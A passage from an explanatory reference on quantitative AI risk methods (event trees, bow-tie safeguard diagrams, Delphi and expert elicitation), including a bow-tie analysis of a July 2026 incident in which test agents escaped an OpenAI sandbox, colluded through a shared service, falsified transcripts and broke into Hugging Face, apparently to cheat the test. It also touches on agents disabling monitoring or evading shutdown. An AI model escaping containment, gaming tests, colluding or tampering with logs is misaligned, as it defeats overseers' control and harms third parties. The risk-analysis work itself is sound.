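The assessor then combines the coarse bands for likelihood and severity in a matrix with ten levels of risk. A report card summarises the results for all hazards.

The invented developer's biological hazard illustrates the procedure. The relevant aspect is the model's knowledge of biology, and tests have shown that the capability exists. With about two breaches a year, somebody will very probably misuse it. About 1 breach in 1,000 leads to an attack, so the yearly chance of an attack is about 1 in 500, which is in the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

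Working backwards from an outbreak might also reveal a route that isn't in the event tree. For example, a legitimate laboratory could cause an accident by following bad safety advice from the model. This accident needs a separate tree because it doesn't involve a determined user.

Bands make it harder to overstate how much anyone knows, but they also hide real improvements. If the developer halved the risk in the example, the yearly chance would fall from about 1 in 490 to 1 in 975, and the hazard would stay in the same band. A further reduction of only 5% would move it down a band. A manager deciding whether to hire more reviewers therefore needs the underlying numbers, even if they are rough.

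Multiplying bands also widens them. If three probabilities each span a tenfold range, their product spans a thousandfold range. With the ten steps of the ransomware scenario, the range would be too wide to be useful, so coarse bands work better with a short chain like the one in the formula.

Murray and colleagues consider the PRA for AI framework systematic but say it could produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Their own approach covers too few scenarios. It favours attacks that have been common in the past, and they concede that the detail needed for credible estimates makes it hard to cover a whole risk. A developer could sensibly use the broader framework to search for hazards, then build a detailed tree for each of the few that seem most serious.

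Detailed numbers are also easier to check against events. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and recorded losses stay flat, analysts know something is wrong with the model. This check works for ransomware because attacks happen all the time, but it would not help much with the invented biological attack, since several centuries without one would be compatible with almost any of the estimates above.

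### Misuse, loss of control and slow harm

Event trees suit misuse because an attacker has to decide to attack and then get past a series of obstacles. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) distinguishes linear risks, for which traditional techniques are suitable, from non-linear risks, in which feedback or unforeseen interactions matter more. Chin classes the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons as linear.

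This seems right up to the moment of an attack, but less so afterwards. Each infected person can infect others, and people change their behaviour as news spreads. Chin also classifies the effects of such weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with an epidemic. An analyst would do better to end the event tree at the release and estimate the harm with an epidemic model.

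Loss of control is harder to represent as an event tree because there is no agreed initiating event. It could be the end of a training run that gave a model harmful aims, the model's release, or its first attempt to avoid oversight. These events differ greatly in frequency, and the first might be impossible to count because it leaves no trace. The order of the safeguards is also uncertain. A user has to get past the model's refusal before the classifier's block becomes relevant, but a capable AI system might disable the monitoring first and then act unmonitored.

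Murray and colleagues are more optimistic. They believe their method applies to loss of control because such a scenario still involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks, and they acknowledge that loss of control has no real baseline, since it could not happen without AI.

Event trees suit some parts of frontier AI risk. An analyst could start from an agent in a test trying to contact a computer outside its sandbox, count such attempts in the network logs, and add branches for whether the connection is blocked, whether an alarm goes off and whether the agent is shut down. The tree would cover one kind of escape, but it would not show why the agent tried or what it would do if it succeeded.

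Event trees are poorly suited to slow social harm. If AI gradually reduces the demand for office workers, no single event starts the process, and no safeguard succeeds or fails at an identifiable moment. The effects can also alter the causes, since falling wages may lead some firms to keep people they would otherwise have replaced, and political pressure may change the law. Murray and colleagues explicitly do not claim that their method works for labour-market disruption or similar diffuse harms. An analyst could still draw a tree with branches such as "unemployment rises" and "government responds", but the dates and thresholds would be arbitrary, and different choices could give very different totals.

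## Mapping safeguards with a bow-tie

An analyst who has drawn a fault tree and an event tree already has most of the material for a bow-tie, because the trees show the causes of one undesired event and the harm that could follow. The bow-tie omits the gates and probabilities and adds the safeguard on each path, what could weaken it and who has to keep it working.

### Drawing the diagram

The steps below follow *Bow Ties in Risk Management* (2018), a handbook written mainly for the process industries. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published it with the Energy Institute, a professional body for the energy sector. It is a "concept book", a label CCPS uses for techniques that are not yet standard practice or on which the industry has not agreed, so its rules are advice from experienced users, not requirements.

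The analyst first names the hazard and the top event, which is the moment when people lose control of the hazard. For the invented developer, the hazard is the model's knowledge of biology. The top event can be the same one used in the fault tree: a determined user gets a complete dangerous answer before a reviewer closes the account. Nobody has been harmed at that point, which leaves room for barriers on the right of the diagram.

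The threats go on the left, each on its own line because different barriers apply to each. One threat is a user who disguises a request on an ordinary account, and another is a user who obtains the login of a laboratory exempt from screening and monitoring. The handbook advises analysts to draw human error as something that weakens a barrier. A careless reviewer therefore does not get a line, since carelessness alone gives nobody a dangerous answer.

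The analyst then places the preventive barriers along each line in the order they act. On the right, the analyst adds the consequences and the barriers that limit them in the same way. If the consequence is an attack, for example, a laboratory supplier could refuse the attacker's order, or the health service could treat people early enough to limit deaths, but the developer controls neither of these barriers.

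The last step is to ask what would defeat each barrier. Many engineers know these weaknesses as escalation factors, but CCPS and the Energy Institute prefer "degradation factors", and they use "degradation controls" for the upkeep that counters them. For the invented developer, the result might look like this:

| Barrier | Where it stands | What could weaken it | Upkeep | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
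| Refusal training | Both threats | A new disguise; a retrained version that answers more | Attack tests before each release | Training team |
| Classifier that blocks exchanges | Ordinary accounts only | An outage; a change in how the model writes | Stop the service during outages; send it known dangerous exchanges daily | Safety engineers |
| Account monitoring and closure | Ordinary accounts only | A long queue | Limit new accounts when the queue passes a set length | Review manager |
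| Supplier refuses the order | Between the answer and an attack | A supplier that does not check its customers | Outside the developer's control | Suppliers |

A manager can see at once from the bow-tie that refusal training is the only safeguard between a stolen laboratory login and a dangerous answer. The fault tree could have shown the same gap, but fewer people would have read it.

The list of weaknesses also depends on what the developer sells. Research cited by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, shows that further training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's refusals. A developer that lets customers retrain its model would need a row for this weakness, and probably a barrier in front of the retraining service.

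### What counts as a barrier

It is easy to put too many barriers on a bow-tie. Johnson, Manton and colleagues (2018), in a conference paper also titled *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, reproduce a drilling contractor's diagram with 20 preventive barriers and 32 mitigating ones. They worry that managers and operators who see so many barriers will conclude that an accident cannot happen. The CCPS and Energy Institute guidance therefore counts a barrier only if it is effective, independent and auditable, which typically leaves one to five on each threat's line.

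An effective barrier can, by itself, stop the threat from reaching the top event or, on the right of the diagram, reduce the harm. An emergency shutdown valve alone fails this test, because it needs something to sense the pressure and something to order it to close. Johnson and colleagues require every active barrier to detect, decide and act. Account monitoring passes only if the software flags an account, a reviewer judges it and somebody closes it.

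This test concerns what a barrier can do when it works as designed, not how often it works. Refusal training that fails 1 time in 10 still passes, because a refusal ends the attempt. Johnson and colleagues treat a barrier's designed strength and its present condition as further properties, and a developer should record both.

Independence is harder to establish. On the line for overpressure in a process plant, Johnson and colleagues count the control system and the alarm as one barrier unless the engineers can show that they use separate instruments. By the same rule, the invented developer should count refusal training and the classifier as one barrier until it has tested them together, because there is evidence that a carefully worded request can get past both kinds of system. The rule is strict, since the two would not always fail together, but it rightly requires the developer to show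 that they are independent.

A barrier is auditable if somebody can check that it still works. The classifier is auditable because the developer can test it with planted exchanges. Refusal training can also be audited, but less reliably, because a model might recognise the test.

These tests exclude much of what companies do for safety. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a storage tank with a high-level alarm and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow. The trip might fail because nobody inspected it, or because a technician put it back into service wrongly. Inspection and staff training make those failures less likely, but neither can stop the tank from overflowing by itself. They belong beside the trip as upkeep, or in the company's wider management system if they apply to nearly every barrier.

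### Published bow-ties for AI

According to Koessler and Schuett, Chin used a bow-tie in 2022 to map controls on the release of a harmful AI system. Their own review includes two bow-ties, one on a model copying itself and one on users bypassing usage limits. They call the entries "controls", meaning mechanisms that are supposed to keep a risk from materialising, which is a broader category than barriers.

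Human review and account suspension, for instance, are both suggested controls. Under the detect-decide-act rule, they belong to one barrier, because a reviewer can stop a user only if the account can be suspended, and someone must decide to suspend it. Drawing them as separate barriers would count the same protection twice.

A block on large outgoing transfers could be a barrier against a model copying itself, but a test of whether the model can do so could not, because a model deployed after a bad result would be no more contained than before. The results could still persuade a company to delay a release or add a barrier. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave an outside group early access to GPT-4 and Claude for tests of this kind.

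Touzet and colleagues' bow-tie on loss of control has the same problem, because it lists red teaming and interpretability tools as barriers. Red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, may discover that an agent evades its shutdown command, but the agent will keep evading it unless an engineer fixes the fault. Like inspecting the tank's trip, red teaming helps maintain a barrier but cannot replace one.

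Interpretability tools could provide information or form part of a barrier, depending on how they are used. A researcher who studies a model's internal workings in the laboratory produces information. If a developer ran a probe on those workings while the agent was acting, and connected it to a system that paused the agent, the probe and that system could together form a barrier, with the probe doing the detection. The Frontier Model Forum lists such probes among measures for detection and intervention, but being listed does not show that they work well enough.

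The Forum also separates protective measures from assessments of whether those measures work, and it puts red teams in the second group. Several of its other entries fit a bow-tie as follows:

| Measure | Place in a bow-tie |
|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Reduces the hazard, though a user may be able to supply the missing knowledge |
| A classifier that blocks exchanges | Barrier |
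| Verifying users before giving them access | Barrier on any path that needs that access |
| Paying outsiders to report weaknesses | Information about barriers |
| Sharing information about threats with other organisations | Information; somebody else has to act on it |

Red teaming is worth doing, but a board that counted it as a barrier would overcount its barriers by one. The board would also have no obvious place to record who must fix what the red team finds.

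### A bow-tie of the Hugging Face intrusion

In a real case from July 2026, AI agents escaped an OpenAI test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to cheat on the test. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and exploit weaknesses in software. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

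The bow-tie below is this reference's own reading of the August 2026 reports. The hazard is a large group of agents skilled at breaking into computers. The top event is "an agent in the test reaches the internet without permission", and the consequence is the intrusion into Hugging Face. The main threat is an agent that cannot solve its task and looks for an answer elsewhere. This threat was common, because 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board.

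Johnson and colleagues suggest marking each barrier's condition with a colour: green for effective, yellow for partly effective, red for not effective, white for no data and black for deactivated. The table uses black for barriers that OpenAI had in place elsewhere but did not apply to this test.

| Barrier | Side | Condition during the intrusion | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety instructions and automatic review of risky actions | Left | Black | Prompt and review rules for workloads that restart |
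| Sandbox and limits on outgoing traffic | Left | Red | Two separate layers of network control |
| Isolation of agents from one another | Right | Red | Removal of the shared service through which they communicated |
| Monitoring of agents' written reasoning | Right | Black | Compulsory for the most capable models in training and tests that involve tools |
| Security alarms and on-call staff | Right | Red | A pause unless staff can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
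| Hugging Face's access controls | Right | Yellow | Closed entry routes and stricter controls on its clusters |

Isolation between agents is on the right side of the bow-tie because it would have limited the damage from an escape. If one agent had reached the internet but had been unable to communicate with the others, OpenAI would have had a much smaller problem.

### Barriers that failed together

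The limits on outgoing traffic and the isolation between agents would have failed the independence test, because both depended on the same internal service, which supplied the agents with software packages. Both failed through that service. OpenAI had tested the sandbox but did not know about some of the flaws that let agents reach the internet. However, according to OpenAI's longer technical report, the first message board, in May, required no such flaw because the agents used access that OpenAI had given them. Someone auditing the isolation between agents could have found that weakness without discovering anything new about the software.

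OpenAI had deliberately left other barriers off to measure the models' full capabilities. In preliminary tests after the incident, it found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold cut, applied crudely to the 700 agents that joined the attack, would still leave seven, so a measure that restrains most agents may not block the path when so many run at once.

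The security alarms illustrate why a barrier needs all three functions. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the run. Detection had worked, but no action followed, and the run continued until the package service broke down on 4 July.

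After a second alarm on 5 July, OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. The alarm that finally led OpenAI to stop the tests came on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion ended. Agents had set it off by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, a different path from the main intrusion.

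Johnson and colleagues propose five questions for a review of weakened barriers. Have the threats or the demands on the barriers changed? What condition is each barrier in? Is it safe to continue? Does the operation need immediate repairs or temporary barriers? How will the company prioritise the longer-term work? OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July addressed the question about immediate repairs. Asking whether the threats had changed might have raised more doubt about restarting, since the agents had already shown that they would exploit a service meant only to provide them with software. This is easier to see in hindsight, but an internal team had noticed both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May. The leaders responsible for the response in July did not know how significant the board was.

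OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### What limited the damage and what OpenAI added

No single barrier clearly ended the intrusion. METR found that activity wound down after many agents' runs terminated on 12 July, but it does not know why so many stopped at once. Unless somebody stopped them because of the attack, this was luck and does not belong on the diagram. Hugging Face's access controls blocked attempts by at least one agent to get further into its systems. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) also lists the steps the company took to remove the intruders, including rebuilding the affected machines and replacing stolen credentials.

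Some agents declined to take part, and a few tried to stop others. Better training could make such restraint a stronger barrier, but it did not block the path here because hundreds of other agents carried on.

Of OpenAI's additions, the separate layers of network control address the shared failure most directly. If the sandbox and the surrounding cluster each restrict traffic, and neither relies on the other or on a common service, one flaw should no longer be enough to get past both. OpenAI also plans to use its own models to attack these controls continuously. This is valuable upkeep because a new software release could easily reopen a route that engineers had closed.

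Monitoring the agents' written reasoning becomes a barrier only when somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI now pages its security and research staff about the most severe alerts and expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This procedure may matter more than the monitor itself, because in June staff looked at an alarm and let the run continue. Under the new rule, they should pause if in doubt. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered the page.

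OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result is weaker evidence than it sounds. An incident the monitor's designers did not have in mind will be a better test.

The monitor's independence also depends on whether agents can tamper with its evidence. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors receive. If that is right, the monitor is independent of the agents in this respect, but an auditor should keep checking.

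METR took no payment for the investigation, apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and had access to more than a thousand transcripts. But it did not examine OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs, and it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. The account of the earlier warnings and nearly all the entries in the table's last column are therefore based on the companies' own descriptions.

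### Limits of a bow-tie

A bow-tie draws each threat as a separate line to the top event, but the agents shared discoveries, divided up the work and built on one another's access. Material left behind by the July intruders later helped agents from another model regain administrator access to OpenAI's package service, so a consequence on one line became a threat on another. Analysts can chain several bow-ties to show such a sequence, but the diagram soon becomes hard to read and still does not represent a group that learns as it goes.

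The diagram also doesn't show how often barriers fail, separately or together. The independence test helps only if somebody investigates whether the barriers are independent. If the analyst just ticks a box for each one, the diagram could give readers unjustified confidence that they wouldn't have had without it.

Colours carry a similar danger. Johnson and colleagues warn that a dashboard may show a barrier as healthy because of data that are months or years old. An AI developer's classifier could stay green because it passed tests against last year's disguised requests. Every colour should therefore have a date beside it, and white would often be the right colour after a new model release.

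Supporters of the technique can accept most of these criticisms because they do not use it to estimate risk. Johnson and colleagues discourage elaborate barrier scores, partly because people may game the scores. They stress that risk falls when someone repairs a barrier, adds another or stops the operation, not when the diagram is finished. They recommend that newcomers start with two or three bow-ties and use them in regular reviews before drawing more. Their case rests on experience in the process industries rather than accident statistics, and several of them worked on the handbook they recommend.

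This more modest use seems to suit an AI developer well. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes clearer rules on which teams must respond to an alarm, who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. A company that named an owner for every barrier before a test would have to settle those questions. It would still need test results or expert estimates to judge how likely the barriers were to fail.

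## Getting numbers from experts with Delphi

The event tree needs both how often the invented developer's classifier misses a dangerous exchange, which the developer can test, and how many users would act on a dangerous answer, which it can't. The earlier value of 1 user in 50 was made up. A real developer would have to ask experts on biology, crime or terrorism, and how it collects and combines their answers can change the result a great deal.

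### The rounds

Delphi starts with questions that have a numerical answer, at least in principle. "How dangerous are these users?" is too vague. "Of 1,000 users who get a complete dangerous answer past all three safeguards, how many will try to use it within a year?" is better, though experts will still want to know what counts as trying. A facilitator sends the questions to the panel, which can be a handful of people or more than a hundred. Each person replies alone and gives reasons. For the next round, the facilitator sends the panel either all the replies, without names, or a summary. According to Koessler and Schuett, a panel typically goes through two to four rounds and stops when its members agree or their opinions no longer change.

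The reasons panellists give are often more useful than their numbers. One panellist might answer 100 in 1,000, because anyone who has worked to get past three safeguards must badly want the answer. Another might say 1 in 1,000, because most people who break AI safeguards do it for fun. These two mainly disagree about who the users are. The facilitator could split the question in two, asking what share of the users mean harm and what share of those would act. The developer could then search its logs for evidence on the first question.

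It is risky to end a Delphi study because the panel agrees. A panellist may move towards the average because of a good argument or because they are tired of being the odd one out, and the numbers look the same either way. It seems safer to stop when the answers no longer change between rounds, and to report any remaining disagreement.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a typical three-round study takes three to four months and that experts may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. An AI developer could replace the model before the study ends. Outside experts may also need confidential test results, but Koessler and Schuett point out that some will refuse to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and that a company may not trust even those who sign with its most sensitive information.

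### IDEA and Cooke's method

The IDEA protocol is a shorter method related to Delphi, named after its four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts first study the question alone and give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is between the two limits. They then discuss their answers with a facilitator and privately give a second estimate, and the analyst combines the results mathematically.

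The discussion is meant to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and panellists don't have to agree at the end. They can exchange arguments faster this way, but junior panellists lose some of the protection that anonymity offers. The usual practice is to ask everyone for a 90% range. Here, each expert gives a range and says how confident they are in it, which is meant to reduce overconfidence. The analyst then fits a curve to each expert's numbers so that one expert's 60% range can be compared with another's 90% range.

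Neither procedure checks whether an expert is any good at estimating. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out in a 1991 book, does so by mixing in test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question, experts give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, the true values should fall below the lowest figure 5% of the time, in each of the two middle bands 45% of the time, and above the highest 5% of the time. With N test questions, pᵢ for these four expected shares and sᵢ for the observed ones:

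calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ))

The χ² distribution here has three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst multiplies this score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to any expert whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

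The calibration score falls steeply as an expert's ranges miss more true values. On 20 test questions, an expert scores 1 if two true values fall outside their ranges, one on each side, and the rest are evenly split around their medians. Four misses, again balanced, give a score of about 0.62, and ten give about 0.00014. An expert with ten misses therefore has almost no influence, even if nobody on the panel is more eminent. The method is designed to weight experts this way, but the answer from a panel of nine could then rest on one or two people.

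Weighting experts by performance does not always change the result. Bamber and colleagues (2019) used Cooke's method to question 22 specialists about how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For strong warming by 2050, the performance-weighted median was close to the median of about 120 millimetres that Lorenz and Fritz obtained by weighting the experts equally.

### Choosing how to combine the estimates

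Three experts estimate the chance that a breach at the invented developer leads to an attack. They answer 1 in a million, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is their sum divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product:

(0.000001 + 0.001 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.034, or 3.4%

(0.000001 × 0.001 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.0005, or 0.05%

The earlier event tree had 2.05 breaches a year when the safeguards shared a weakness. The choice of rule then has the following effect.

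| Rule | Chance that a breach leads to an attack | Expected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 3.4% | One every 14 years |
| Median | 0.1% | One every 490 years |
| Geometric mean | 0.05% | One every 1,050 years |

Suppose a company refused to release any model with more than one expected attack per century. With the same evidence, it would hold this model back under the first rule and release it under the other two.

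The arithmetic mean is the right answer if one of the three experts is correct and nobody knows which. It depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. If the most sceptical expert said 1 in a billion instead of 1 in a million, the mean would hardly change, but adding a fourth expert who thought the chance negligible would cut it to 2.5%. The geometric mean is suitable if the estimates are imprecise readings of a single quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It is sensitive to very low estimates, so the same change by the most sceptical expert would reduce it tenfold, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero. Using the median means assuming that the middle expert is about right, however far away the other estimates are.

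For a catastrophe, the arithmetic mean is the better choice if the experts really disagree, because the possibility that the most worried expert is right accounts for most of the expected harm. But one person who misreads the question can also dominate the mean. The discussion in IDEA is valuable because it lets the panel catch a misreading before anyone averages the estimates. The developer should also choose its rule for combining the estimates before it sees them, or it will be tempted to pick the rule that permits the release.

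In SaferAI's cyber report, Murray and colleagues effectively used the arithmetic approach for total risk, because every expert was equally likely to supply the values for each run of their simulation. With the human panel's estimates, the average damage was higher than the damage in at least three quarters of the runs, because a minority of very bad outcomes pulled the average up.

### The record of expert panels

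There is reasonable evidence that Delphi improves accuracy when experts estimate quantities with known values or make short-term forecasts. Koessler and Schuett cite a 1999 review by Rowe and Wright, which found that Delphi usually beat both the average of separate individual judgements and unstructured group discussion on these questions. Accuracy seemed to depend heavily on how much detail the experts exchanged between rounds, and on their knowledge and forecasting skill.

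For long-range forecasts, Koessler and Schuett found only one study, by Parente and Anderson-Parente (2011), which looked back over 30 years at a Delphi exercise on the American mental health profession. The panel correctly judged whether an event would happen in 14 of 18 scenarios, and its timing for those was off by about one to five years. Someone tossing a coin would do that well less than 2% of the time. But chance is a weak baseline, and a forecaster who always predicted that current trends would continue might have scored well too. Changes in a profession also have many precedents, unlike an attack aided by an AI model.

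Nuclear engineers have relied on expert estimates for decades. NUREG-1150 (1990), a US assessment of severe accidents at five plants, used several hundred experts to estimate hundreds of parameters over several years, according to Lorenz and Fritz. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses the approach. This shows that a regulator can accept expert judgement when the procedure is careful and documented. It is weaker evidence that the estimates were accurate, because severe accidents are too rare to check most of them. The reactor experts also had decades of engineering tests to draw on.

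In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its standing panel substantially underestimates AI progress. A developer that asked such a panel when a model would be able to help with a dangerous task would probably get a date that was too late.

SaferAI's studies avoid part of this problem, because they take the capability as given and leave its date to direct testing.

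### From Cybench scores to risk estimates

Before launching GPT-4, OpenAI consulted professional forecasters, who predicted, among other things, that delaying the launch would reduce competitive pressure between developers. Koessler and Schuett suggest using Delphi for such decisions and for predicting dangerous capabilities before a training run. The published studies use it more narrowly, to fill in one row of a risk model at a time.

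In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), Murray, Papadatos and colleagues used IDEA to turn scores on a hacking test into a probability. The test, Cybench, has 40 exercises in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The difficulty of each exercise is measured by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. The researchers picked five exercises, with times ranging from seven minutes to five and a half hours.

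The scenario was a criminal group attacking a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. For each exercise, the experts estimated the chance that the group would succeed in creating and deploying malware if it had access to a model that could solve that exercise but none harder. The researchers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, a figure from professional forecasters in another study. The experts had seven and a half minutes to read about each exercise and give a first estimate, five minutes for discussion and two and a half for a final answer.

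The experts put the chance at 30–35% with early 2025 models and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. The first range soon went out of date. In the SaferAI cyber report at the end of that year, the best model solved 55% of Cybench.

The disagreement behind these ranges is more informative than the ranges. The experts worked in two groups with the same materials, and Lorenz and Fritz calculated that the groups' estimates ended up 16.6 percentage points apart on average. Members of Group A thought that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that solved hard exercises would help them a lot. Members of Group B replied that real malware development is messy, with many connected problems, and that solving isolated puzzles is weak evidence of how much a model would help with it. They also thought that few criminals would know how to use a model well.

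Discussion brought estimates within a group closer together. On the fourth exercise, three members of Group A began with 55%, 40% and 60% and finished with 60%, 55% and 60%. Group B settled on lower figures for reasons that sound just as sensible. An analyst who had run only Group A could easily have taken its convergence as a sign of accuracy, and further discussion within either group would not have revealed the difference. More studies should run two panels separately as an inexpensive check.

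The study was a small pilot. Of the twenty experts invited, seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded two of those seven for misunderstanding the task. The published table has only five final estimates for the third exercise. Several participants felt pushed to raise their figure each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the exercise every time or just once. Any of these details could change an estimate by more than the effect the study was meant to measure.

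The panel for the cyber report was a little larger and had much more time. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. A full set was 50 estimates per person per round, covering ten factors at five difficulty levels, each with a range and reasons. To save effort, the researchers did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time without AI. The first round came before a workshop run by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, and the second came after it.

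Some answers look like slips. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently by oversight. Another gave the same estimate for every level of difficulty. The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues. The correlation between the two varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. This suggests that a wide range from one expert may mean the same as a narrow range from another, though it doesn't measure accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong. Cooke's test questions could help correct for these differences, but neither SaferAI study used them.

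### Language models as estimators

Nine scenarios like the ransomware one require thousands of estimates, far more than nine busy people can supply, so SaferAI tried using a language model instead. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, each describing a cybersecurity expert with a different background, and asked each for estimates in a single round. A human expert then checked all the results for implausible values.

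On the one scenario the human panel also estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of criminal groups or the damage per attack, were often lower, by up to 70%. If all three quantities in the ransomware model were 70% too low, the total would be 37 times too low. The human panel expected an increase in total risk that was in places more than ten times what the model's figures implied.

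Nobody knows whether the model's estimates or the human panel's were closer to the truth, but the model made one clear error either way. The researchers told it that an AI able to solve a hard exercise could also solve all the easier ones, yet it sometimes estimated that the more capable AI would help criminals less. The human panel was more consistent, perhaps because its members could see all the exercises side by side.

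Lorenz and Fritz carried out more thorough checks in 2026. Most risk estimates can't be compared with a known true value, so they tested whether a panel of language models could estimate quantities that can. They hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked for the missing one. Across three benchmarks, panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the panels' advantage mostly disappeared, which suggests that the panels had been using real knowledge about the agents.

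This is good evidence that language models can estimate test scores, but much weaker evidence that they can estimate risks. Predicting how one AI agent will rank against twenty others requires no knowledge of criminals, which is what the human experts disagreed about. The panels' stated ranges were also too narrow to take literally, since they contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

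Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the Cybench study with language models. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of Group A on average, much closer than the two human groups were to each other. That is reassuring only for a reader who already agrees with Group A. On the ice sheets, both models' medians for 2050 under strong warming were about half those of the human experts. (Fritz is also a co-author of SaferAI's cyber report, so the two evaluations of language models as estimators are not fully independent.)

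Changing the persona affects the estimates less than changing the model. On the ransomware questions, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert answering five times than to a panel. A developer that uses this method should include models from several companies and report the first-round spread, as Lorenz and Fritz advise, although models from different companies also tend to share mistakes.

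The method's main strength is that it is easy to repeat. In the ransomware study, both panels of language models estimated that the ransom from a successful attack would be lower with AI than without it, which made no sense. Their written reasoning showed that most of the panellists had multiplied the briefing's 30% chance of payment by its typical payment of $550,000, although the question asked only about the size of the payment. After the researchers reworded the question and ran it again, GPT-5.1's answers moved to within 6% of the human median. Making the same correction with a human panel would have taken another round of emails, and the researchers might not have noticed the problem. This suggests that language models have a modest but useful role in testing questionnaires before experts see them.

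Jackson and colleagues worry that it is circular to use a language model to help estimate how dangerous language models are. Any bias in such models would enter the assessment, and a very capable model might detect how its answers will be used. They also expect policymakers to trust these estimates less than those of human experts, even where the models forecast as well. They do not reject the method, because people who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce. But for the few estimates that determine whether a developer releases a model, a human panel still seems worth the months it takes.

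### Events without precedent

Koessler and Schuett warn that forecasting is especially hard for unprecedented events, and that companies should not take Delphi results at face value. A more basic objection is that experts can't be calibrated on such events. Calibration means that events someone calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time, which requires a series of similar events. On this view, an expert who gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of an AI-assisted epidemic is only expressing a feeling as a number.

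Defenders of expert estimates can reply that an analyst can break the epidemic into steps instead of asking about it directly, and can test the experts' skill on some of those steps. For example, the hypothetical developer could ask a panel to predict how many planted exchanges its classifier will miss, or how many users will try again after a refusal, and score the predictions within weeks.

The reply is strongest for very small probabilities, which are almost impossible to score as single estimates. If an expert says "1 in 1,000" about events that really happen 1 time in 100, there is still a 5% chance that none of them will occur in 300 cases, and few experts will ever answer that many such questions. Splitting the event into three steps with a probability of 1 in 10 each gives the same 1 in 1,000, and an analyst can check predictions of 1 in 10 with a few dozen cases.

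However, the steps that experts can practise on are mostly ones that a developer can already measure, such as the safeguards in the invented event tree. The later steps, such as how many users act on the answer and how many of those succeed, have few recorded cases, and an expert who predicts classifier tests well may not estimate these steps well. The best scorer on the test questions may be a machine-learning engineer who knows nothing about terrorists, and applying Cooke's weights across the whole tree would give that engineer the most influence over the later steps too. Separate test questions for each subject would reduce this problem, but some subjects, such as past attempts to make biological weapons, offer few cases to ask about.

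Breaking the question into steps therefore shows where the uncertainty is but doesn't remove it. If the developer knows its safeguards' joint failure rate to within 20%, but the experts' estimates for a later step range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the overall estimate is still uncertain by a factor of a hundred. Splitting the question can also introduce errors, because experts have to judge each step assuming the previous ones succeeded, which is easy to forget.

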